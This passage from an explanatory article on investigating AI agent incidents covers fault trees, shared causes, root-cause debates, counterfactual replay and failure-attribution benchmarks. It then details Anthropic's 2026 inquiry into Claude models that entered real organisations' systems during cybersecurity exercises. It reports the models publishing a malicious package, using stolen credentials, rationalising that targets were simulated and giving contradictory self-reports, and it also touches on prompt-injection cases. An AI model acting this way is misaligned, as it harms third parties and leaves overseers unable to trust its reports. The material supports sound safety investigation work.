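Ordinary testing could easily hide this. If the filter caught every malicious text that the model would have ignored anyway, it would miss only 16% of malicious texts overall (80% of the 20% that the model complies with). An analyst who used that average in the tree would calculate a risk of 1.6 in 10,000, a fifth of the true figure. To avoid this error, testers have to record whether the model and the filter fail on the same texts.

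The tree also helps compare fixes. Tightening the permissions so that they allow the harmful action in 5% of cases instead of 50% would cut the risk tenfold, even with the poor filter. The permissions don't depend on the model interpreting the text correctly, so an input that the model misinterprets won't loosen them.

Fault trees work less well when no single part has failed. The changes that may have made GPT-4o excessively flattering had each looked beneficial alone, so an analyst would have struggled to mark any of them as a fault. STAMP, a method from systems engineering, treats accidents as a loss of control over a whole system, which can happen even when every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI. The analyst starts from a loss and a hazard, then works out how someone or something came to take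 an unsafe action or carry out a safe one badly. One causal factor in the paper is that developers trained an agent to value privacy highly, which would not usually count as a defect.

### Causes that products share

The agent and its filter shared a cause of failure because they ran on the same model. Separate products can have the same problem. Suppose ten companies run agents, and each agent has a 20% chance of complying with a new piece of malicious text. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all ten comply is about one in ten million. If they run on the same model and respond to the text in the same way, it is 20%. On average two agents comply in both cases, but in the second case either all ten comply or none do. An attacker who succeeds against one product can then try the same text on the other nine.

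An investigator should therefore ask which other products share each factor. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said that the employee changed the prompt of the "response bot" on X, so a company using the same model with its own prompt would not have had the Grok instruction. But its model would still have followed an irrelevant instruction in almost any conversation, which would have been useful to know.

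Using models from different developers reduces some shared causes but not others. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents in simulated environments and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in them. On incidents caused by malicious instructions, the models did harm in 0% to 28% of runs, depending on the model. A filter built on a different model could therefore help a lot in the example above, if that model was one of the better ones. On incidents where an agent had acted on the wrong target, all five models did harm in 17% to 21% of runs.

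The models failed in the same situation in at least one case, though similar averages alone don't prove that they do so in general. The researchers rebuilt an incident in which an OpenAI agent had entered restricted parts of Australian government health portals, and they gave the browser a saved sign-in. Five models ran three times each and used the sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of the 15 runs, so every model did it at least twice. The setup was part of the shared cause, and it would have remained if a deployer had only switched to another developer's model.

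### The dispute over root causes

Regulators and customers often ask for the "root cause" of an incident. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of surgical incidents in a Scottish hospital, defines it in the usual way, as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. All four events in the fault tree fit this definition, because the harm requires the malicious text to arrive, the model to comply, the filter to fail and the permissions to allow the action. The definition therefore doesn't single out any one of them as the root cause.

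Critics in safety science make a similar objection. Shappell and Wiegmann wrote that accidents do not have a single cause, and that even naming a "primary" one is "fraught with problems". *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, found that oversimplification was the main criticism of root cause analysis. The name suggests that one cause starts a straight line of events. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes "root cause seduction", the temptation to look for a single cause or a few, and reports that analyses often stop at human error. According to *It's time to step it up*, hospital teams tend to settle on the first cause they find, such as a nurse not following a procedure.

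Defenders can reply that the critics have in mind root cause analysis done badly. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* describes it as a way to find problems in the system and avoid focusing on individual mistakes, and the main US hospital accreditor has required it for serious incidents since 1995. It can also include several techniques, such as fault trees, and none of them limits an investigator to one cause. The critics are right that the phrase "root cause" suggests a single cause, but a good investigator can work around that in practice.

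Evidence from AI incidents supports looking for more than one cause. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes controls for companies' AI agents, sorted 62 documented failures by the layer of the system where each mainly arose. In 51 of them (82%), a second layer also contributed. The true share could be lower, because the figure depends on how readily the coders added a second label and the framework assumes that layers affect each other.

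One set of complaints can have several unrelated causes. In August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude, Anthropic's model. At first, the company could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the investigation eventually found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that ran the model. A team looking for one root cause might have fixed the first bug and stopped investigating while some users still had the problem.

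Abandoning root cause analysis does not guarantee better results. The National Health Service in England has replaced it with methods that examine the whole system. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. The newer reports scored higher for taking a systems approach (2.0 out of 2, against 1.14) and for the quality of their recommendations (1.86 against 1.0). But most of the proposed solutions in both groups were administrative measures, the weakest category. Reminders to follow existing policies or standards made up 16% of solutions in the older reports and 19% in the newer ones. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that investigators can describe a system well and still propose mostly weak solutions.

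Investigators still need a way to choose among causes, since almost any incident has more than anyone can fix. For a general-purpose model, it is reasonable to prioritize factors that someone can change and that could contribute to many other incidents. The 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice partly allows for this, because its "root cause analysis" covers the outputs that led to a serious incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", not just a single cause. But a developer could satisfy that wording by explaining why the model produced a harmful command, without asking why the product had permission to run it.

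## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the system

The contributing factors on an investigator's list are hypotheses until someone tests them. With an AI agent, an investigator can come close to repeating the incident with one factor changed. A run does not normally change the model, so an investigator who restores the conversation, the files and the tools can restart the agent from any step, as many times as necessary. Aviation investigators can't put a crew back in the cockpit with no memory of the accident to see whether a working bulb would have prevented the crash.

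### Why reading the transcript is not enough

A transcript records what happened before the harm, but not what would have happened if an earlier step had gone differently. Suppose an agent ignores a warning and deletes a database ten steps later. Ignoring the warning may have led to the deletion. Or the agent may ignore such warnings in most runs, almost always without harm, and something else caused the deletion this time. The transcript looks the same in both cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading and labelling a finished transcript.

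Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for testing safety. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack led to unsafe behaviour, the malicious content had reached the agent in a response from a simulated online service, rather than through local files or the agent's memory. This does not show that service responses are the most dangerous route, because ActBench's designers had put the malicious content there in 84.6% of the test cases. After adjusting for the type of attack and the type of risky behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether the route made any difference.

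Successful runs contain mistakes too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) mixed ten successful runs of a coding agent with failed ones and asked several models to find the first mistake in each. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Someone who reads only failed runs will find mistakes in them whether or not those mistakes affected the outcome.

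### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause in four steps:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the harmful step.
2. Make copies, and change one thing in half of them.
3. Let the agent continue from every copy.
4. Compare how often the two groups end in harm.

The effect of the change is the difference between two probabilities:

P(harm | changed) − P(harm | unchanged)

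Suppose an agent emailed a customer list to a stranger, and the investigator suspects a line in the system prompt that tells it to resolve every request without delay. The investigator restores the recorded state and has the agent continue from it 200 times with the prompt unchanged and 200 times with the line removed. With the line, 60 runs (30%) end in harm. Without it, 10 runs (5%) do. (These numbers are invented.)

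0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25

Removing the line lowers the share of harmful runs by 25 percentage points. The 95% interval for the fall is about 18 to 32 points, so the line almost certainly contributed. With only 20 runs of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would be roughly 3 to 47 points, and the line could be a minor factor or the main one. With either number of runs, 5% are still harmful without the line, so it isn't the only cause.

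The investigator has to compare the changed runs with unchanged re-runs, not with the original incident. In this example, 70% of the unchanged runs end harmlessly. If the investigator had corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt and re-run the agent once, the run would probably have been harmless, and the spelling mistake would have looked like the cause. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this effect in failed runs of office-work agents. When they went back to a random step and repeated the agent's own action, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time.

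Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes open-source software that can make five kinds of change to a recorded run. Each suits a different question about an incident:

| Change | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Let the agent choose its action again, with nothing else changed | Could the run still have ended differently at this point? |
| Force a different action | Would asking the user for confirmation have prevented the harm? |
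| Replace a tool's result | Did a missing error message matter? |
| Edit the earlier conversation | Did an instruction or a malicious email matter? |
| Swap the model from this step onwards | Would another model have done the same? |

Removing a line from a prompt also shortens it, so a careful investigator would add a third group of runs in which harmless text of the same length replaces the line. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe experiments that keep the words the same and change only where they appear to come from. In one experiment they cite, changing the apparent source shifted the rate at which models corrected a false claim by 23 to 93 points.

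That kind of edit could help investigate a case like EchoLeak, where outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken an attacker's instructions for the user's. An investigator could present the same instructions as an email in some runs and as a user request in others. If the model complied equally often in both, the labels that mark text as untrusted would not be affecting its behavior.

The edited conversation also has to match the restored files. If the investigator cuts an agent's deletion of a folder from the conversation but leaves the folder missing, the agent continues from a situation that could never have arisen. The replay needs copies of the tools, because 400 test runs with the real ones could send more customer lists to strangers. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason, and tools with real side effects are outside the method's scope.

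### When several steps contribute

In one of Shah's examples, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but that step only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

An investigator might look for the decisive step by re-running the agent from each step in turn and counting how often the refund still goes out. But an agent that redoes an early step also redoes every later one. Re-running from the order lookup would prevent some refunds even if the lookup was irrelevant, because the agent would also decide on the refund again. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, because the outcome is more or less settled after that.

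The rule finds the last good chance to avoid the harm, which may not be the best place for a fix. In the refund case, it points to the agent's decision, although a filter on incoming messages could have removed the instruction before it reached the agent.

Some harms require two errors, so no single step is decisive. Shah tested this case with an artificial process in which harm occurs only if steps A and B both go wrong, while step C is irrelevant. The published figures imply that A and B each go wrong 30% of the time. Both went wrong in the run under investigation.

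If steps A and B stay as they were, harm is certain. Re-running both lowers the probability of harm to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the two errors together account for 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 of the probability. Re-running either step alone lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, a fall of 0.7. But attributing 0.7 to each step would give a total of 1.4, which is more than the 0.91 they account for together.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, avoid this double counting. The analyst starts with both steps free to vary, then fixes them one at a time as they were in the incident. Fixing A first raises the probability of harm from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. Fixing A after B raises it from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.7. A's share is the average of these increases, 0.455. B's share is the same, so the shares add up to 0.91, the full increase from 0.09 to 1. Shah's software,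 which estimates the values from repeated runs, gave A 0.44, B 0.45 and C about 0.

Real runs are much harder to divide up. The number of combinations doubles with each step, so a 20-step run has more than a million, and the software can only sample them. Some combinations may also make no sense. If the analyst keeps the step "refund order 4471" unchanged but lets the agent repeat the lookup, the agent may find a different order. Shah validated the method only on small synthetic processes with known causes, so it isn't clear how meaningful the shares would be for a real agent.

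### Can models name the step at fault?

Replay takes a lot of computing. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations to trace each failed run. It would take much less computing if a model could identify the step at fault by reading the transcript, a task called failure attribution. On Who&When, an early benchmark for this task with human-checked answers, the best accuracy is about 14%, according to Shah.

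People can disagree about which step was at fault, so *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses failures with a known origin. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserts an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs, based on 26 other benchmarks.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested several methods on the text portion of Who&When Pro and on both parts of the original Who&When. Their own method, ReCast, is a small trained network that examines the internal activity of a language model as it reads the transcript. The table shows how often each method named the right step:

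| Method | Who&When Pro | Who&When (algorithm-generated) | Who&When (handcrafted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 26% | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript at once | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 64% | 32% | 19% |
| ReCast | 91% | 45% | 33% |

Every method did worse on Who&When, the original benchmark, where the failures arose naturally. ReCast had been trained on other runs from Who&When Pro but not on Who&When, which explains some of its drop. GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training, and its accuracy with the step-by-step method still fell by half or more. Incidents also arise naturally, so the two right-hand columns are probably the better guide to how the methods would perform on them.

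Some high scores also come from always naming the last step as the decisive one. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that this rule was right 49% of the time on its Who&When Pro cases. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the same rule scored 88% and 96% on two sets of customer-service runs by a small model. According to Canale and Soulis, its score drops to near chance on failures where replay can confirm the decisive step.

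Good records may help a great deal. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had complete technical records of each run and named the right step 97% of the time. They couldn't have done this by always naming the final step or the step where the fault first became visible, because neither was ever correct. But Qwen 3.7 Max, with the same records, named the right step only 34% of the time.

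### Checking the answers by replay

Shen and colleagues used replay to check whether the steps that models identify as mistakes affect the outcome. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured how its chance of success changed from point to point. Four models then read the transcripts and named the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell the most. The researchers measured no fall at 66% of the steps the models named.

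These measurements are noisy because the researchers often had only 16 continuations on each side of a step, so they could easily have missed a small fall. But large falls were rare too. Only four of the 95 different steps they tested lowered the chance of success by 20 points or more. A human annotator with a background in software engineering did not clearly do better, as five of ten steps showed no measured fall.

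Many runs had no single decisive step, because the agent's chance of success fell over several steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows more than one step in a run to count as contributing to the failure. An incident report with one box for "the failing step" could record only one of them.

ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, uses no labels. It simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A model reads the transcript of a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. From the success rate of these runs, they subtract the success rate of five runs that repeat the agent's own action.

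On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points. The lowest scorer, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32, but gained another 15 when it had more room to reason. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to take the shortcut of choosing the last step cut its score from 45 to 28 points.

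In one failure, an agent calculated a customer's compensation and then sent an email that did not meet the requirements. Nine models each rewrote the email, and with their versions the agent succeeded in four or five of five runs, compared with one of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly placed the error one step earlier and changed a refund instead. The agent then failed all five runs, whereas it had succeeded in three of five when it repeated the original refund.

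A successful repair doesn't prove that the model found the cause, because a late action can rescue a run without correcting the original error. GPT-6.1 Sol was also less effective in these runs when it had to prevent a failure as it happened. It raised the success rate by 45 points when it read the whole transcript afterwards, but by 31 points when it watched the same runs live and could step in once.

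Long records also make a cause harder to find. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators of the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face had to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that models tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have read all the relevant evidence. On 50 failures with very long records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 out of 1 for identifying the type of cause, and 0.61 when the researchers repeatedly told it to challenge its answer and look at evidence it had not yet read. On short transcripts, the same prompting often made the model abandon a correct answer.

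For now, a model's answer is best treated as a lead. Asking several models may give a better answer. In ReplayRCA, repairs at the step other models chose most often gained 48 points on average, compared with 31 at other steps. An investigator could therefore replay only the two or three most popular candidates instead of all 60 steps.

### How exact does a replay have to be?

A replay can go wrong if the investigator doesn't restore something that affected the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions instead of an AI model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

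The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, but the runs that followed diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. A computer usually takes its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshots did not record how far along it the live run had got. The restored runs therefore started at a different place in the sequence and had different tool failures. Once the researchers also restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched.

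Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. The first is to compare copies of the same snapshot with one another. The five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong point. The second is to compare the final result with the live run. The two matched every time because the program kept retrying failed tools until it succeeded.

An investigator who only wants to compare rates of harm doesn't need every run to match the original, but the runs need to vary as real runs do. If all 400 copies in the earlier example met the same sequence of tool failures, the interval of 18 to 32 points would apply only to that sequence. The investigator should therefore give each copy fresh random numbers.

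Exact replay may be impossible for a hosted model, which runs on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of the four answers they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 answers matched. Four is a very small sample, but Shah gives a general reason to expect differences. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change tiny rounding errors in the calculation, which can lead to a different word even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

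Most companies that build products on general-purpose models use hosted ones, so they usually can't find out whether removing a line from the prompt would have made one particular run harmless. But they can estimate how often runs from the same point end in harm with and without the line, which is more useful for preventing the next incident. A developer can do the same with its own models, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins.

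Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who uses replay to report how closely unedited replays match the original, which nobody had done for the earlier methods they reviewed. To check the environment, Shen and colleagues repeat the recorded commands and compare each result with the log, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. Only 70 of 94 runs passed. The researchers replaced the failed runs they had to drop, but someone investigating a real incident can't substitute another that is easier to replay.

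Investigators can also use the unchanged runs to check whether they have restored the system accurately. If none of 200 runs ends in harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 1.5%. The incident may have been very bad luck, or the restored system may lack whatever caused it, such as a limit on requests that stopped a customer-support agent from looking up orders. If the system's original state is gone, investigators can only build a similar scenario, which is better for testing whether the incident could happen again than for explaining why it happened.

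### Swapping whole layers

The same method can test a whole layer of a system, such as the model, the system prompt, the scaffolding or the environment. ChainSWE, an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, tested the environment. Coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. So a good part of the failures came from the agents' earlier changes to the code, and an investigator who looked only at the final bug would have blamed the wrong step.

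Swapping layers is particularly useful when a developer and a deployer each suspect the other. Suppose that a bank moves its help desk to a new model and rewrites the system prompt in the same week. The help desk then begins to reveal other customers' details. Investigators run the same set of test conversations with every combination of model and prompt and find these rates of harm (again invented):

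| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 1% |
| New model | 1% | 12% |

The developer could test the new model with the old prompt, find a 1% rate of harm and say the model is safe. The bank could test the new prompt with the old model and say the same about the prompt. Both results would be correct, but neither test includes the combination customers were using. Neither change alone raises the rate of harm, but together they raise it by 11 percentage points.

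Shapley values would assign 5.5 points to each change. That divides responsibility fairly but doesn't help much in choosing a fix, because undoing either change removes all 11 points. The bank could restore the old prompt the same day. The developer would still need to find out what in the new prompt caused the trouble, since other companies may have written something similar. A layer swap doesn't show this, but the investigators could change the prompt one line at a time and repeat the test.

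Investigators should start each conversation from the user's first message. If they swap the model halfway through a recorded run, the new model continues from text the old one wrote and may repeat a mistake it would not have made itself. They also need enough runs. With 200 conversations in each cell of the table, 24 would be harmful in the worst cell and two in each of the others, a clear difference. With 20, investigators would expect only two or three harmful conversations in the worst cell and could easily see none in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

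Each change doubles the number of combinations, so five changes give 32. Testing every combination for something like the GPT-4o update, which included several changes, would therefore take many runs. Investigators could start by undoing one change at a time from the version that failed. In the bank's case, this would immediately have shown that both the model and the prompt mattered, while adding either change alone to the old version would not have reproduced the failure.

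Often no single organisation can run all the combinations. The bank has both prompts and the customer database, but it loses access to the old model once the developer retires it. The developer has both models, but not the bank's prompts or tools. Filling in the table requires the developer to keep old models available to investigators, and the bank to save each prompt before replacing it and share a working copy of the help desk.

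## How Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins in 2026

Anthropic used most of these methods on its own models in 2026. In four cybersecurity exercises, it told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models entered real organisations' systems while searching for the piece of data they had been told to find.

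Anthropic published two diagnoses, six weeks apart. The first mostly blamed the set-up of the tests, while the second also blamed the models.

### The change of diagnosis

On July 30, a week after it began searching old transcripts, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the scaffolding around a model during a test. On this view, the models had done what the exercise asked but were mistaken about where they were. Anthropic thought the mistake was arguably reasonable, because the prompt ruled out internet access and such exercises often include realistic details. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped by itself after recognising its target was real.

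On September 9, Anthropic reported that the models had shown two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intended. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder examples of both before. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

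Anthropic also criticised its own first report, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only basis for them was what Claude had said. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The July report already contained some of the most troubling evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had written that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. Despite this evidence, Anthropic thought in July that the failure was mainly operational. It changed its mind largely because of later experiments on why the models had acted as they did. It could have published the facts in July without settling on a cause.

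### Reading the chain of thought

The incident involving Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and for most of them the model's chain of thought referred to the internet as simulated.

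To check whether the evidence supported this, investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model clearly judged the output to be a sign of a real system for about 1% of actions, treated it as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

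The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and had no reason to comment on every output. But even if every case where it made no comment counted as recognising a real system, the total would be only 28%.

The original model had also been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, while the copies had not. A careful reader of that prompt would also have discounted the first few signs of a real network. So the gap shows that context changed how the model interpreted the evidence, but not that every interpretation was unreasonable. The stronger evidence of bias is that, as the signs accumulated, the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. It even assumed that the security scanners that installed its package were scripted actors in the exercise.

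In five places, the model responded to a sign that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work on either a real or a simulated one. None of these steps was harmful in itself, but the comments suggest that the model gave little weight to the difference.

The chain of thought is already an incomplete guide to what drives a model, and it may become less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

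### Asking the model questions

Investigators also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the model's answers. This imitates someone interrupting the run to ask what is going on.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Within about 180 more actions, that share fell to around 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The share should have risen, because the model was collecting evidence throughout that the internet was real.

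The share also jumped from near zero to about 40% just after a compaction, when software replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. It had fallen after an earlier compaction. Summaries can also pass on a mistake as if it were a fact. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during tests at AISI. The summaries from that run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. An investigator should therefore check what each summary kept and left out.

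Mythos 5's answers also depended on how investigators asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

Sometimes the model admitted there was a small chance of real harm, and investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After a question that made this estimate awkward but gave it no new evidence, it called the estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

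Anthropic concluded that at least one of two contradictory answers could not be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may also have had no settled belief and produced whatever answer fitted the question. In either case, the answers are poor evidence that a sincere mistake caused the incident. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

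### Changing the evidence in front of the model

Investigators used counterfactual replays to test whether Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the internet was simulated. They added signs that the network was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, or signs that it was fake. If the model had acted only because it believed the network was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

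When the model was about to commit to its plan, the signs that the target was real increased how often it said the target might be real from about 11% of runs to 88%. The share of runs in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

This is probably the best evidence against the July diagnosis. The edits changed what the model said about its surroundings without clearly changing what it did, so the stated belief can't have had much effect on its actions.

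The model's belief about whether the host was real did affect its behavior when there was no room for doubt. Investigators inserted one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. After that, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. It seems to have treated any remaining possibility of a simulation as permission to go on. Because the action could harm strangers, it should have stopped unless it had good reason to think they were not real.

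Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended heavily on how recently the model had seen it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Another possible explanation is that the model was continuing a pattern in the edited transcript. If the intervening turns came from the original run, the transcript showed the model receiving an instruction and then ignoring it for three turns. Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by letting the model write those turns itself after seeing the reminder.

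In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The reminder experiment makes this less certain, since the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. A rule in the original instructions might stay effective longer than one inserted after the model has chosen a plan, but the experiment did not test this.

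These replays were not exact. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the tool results. Each run also began with the model's earlier misbehaviour still in the conversation, and a model starting afresh might not have reached that point.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to investigate whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal activity. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely the activity at some point in a text resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes the activity in ordinary sentences.

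When the model called the environment simulated in its chain of thought, it wrote no words of uncertainty such as "probably", but the T-lens detected such words at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had an NLA description suggesting that the environment was real.

NLA descriptions also mentioned rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. One described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the description may just summarise the text.

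NLA output can also be made up, and the T-lens gives only a score for a single word. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest that the model had doubts it did not express. These results agree with the other experiments, which alone make almost as strong a case for biased reasoning.

In a similar test, investigators asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The investigators found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This question produced at most 15 such answers. Even if signs were equally common in both groups, there would be about an even chance of finding none in 15 answers,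 so the comparison means little unless other questions supplied many more.

### How the models differed

The three models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it said about its target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Did it check? | No systematic test | Tested at length and drew the wrong conclusion | Almost never questioned its authority |
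| What stopped it in re-runs | A plain statement that the host was real, or a very recent reminder of the scope | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A clear statement that access was prohibited |

The test environment automatically shut down the research model's intended target after 24 hours. The model then found the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) trying to work out whether what it had found was real. Some of the evidence was mixed. For example, security certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived suspiciously fast. The model labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw each piece in isolation labelled 66% as real. When investigators re-ran this period, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not just chance.

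The model's decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging in July, may have been unusual. When investigators re-ran the model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions and 90% within 400. But if a model that continues once tends to keep going, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

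When investigators began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model always backed off. A neutral opening, used as a control, raised the rate of backing off to 14%, so interrupting the model's reasoning may have had some effect by itself.

The research model also gave up more readily than Mythos 5. Investigators changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run with the new instructions, it quit within four turns of its target shutting down. The lack of an approved way to stop was therefore probably a contributing factor, separate from the model's beliefs about the internet.

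Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. When asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When investigators asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always acknowledged that it had none. It seems to have been able to work this out all along, but it raised questions about ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

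More evidence that the company was real made little difference. Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system in 69% of unmodified re-runs and in 67% after investigators added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. With the banner, almost all of the remaining interaction was reading without changing anything.

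Anthropic examined the fourth incident only briefly. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that the Opus model, unlike Mythos 5 and the research model, never described its surroundings as a simulation. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered that they might belong to an unrelated third party in 1%.

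Anthropic was less concerned about this case because the model had tried to stop. Nobody re-ran it with a working exit, but the research model's behaviour suggests that one could have prevented the incident.

The explanation that the models thought they were in a simulation therefore fits at most two of the four incidents. In the other two, the models did not check whose systems they were entering. A developer that fixed only the confusion about simulations would still have models that knowingly entered real systems because they assumed they had permission.

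### Searching for a cause in training

Anthropic next searched its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found several possible contributors but no single root cause.

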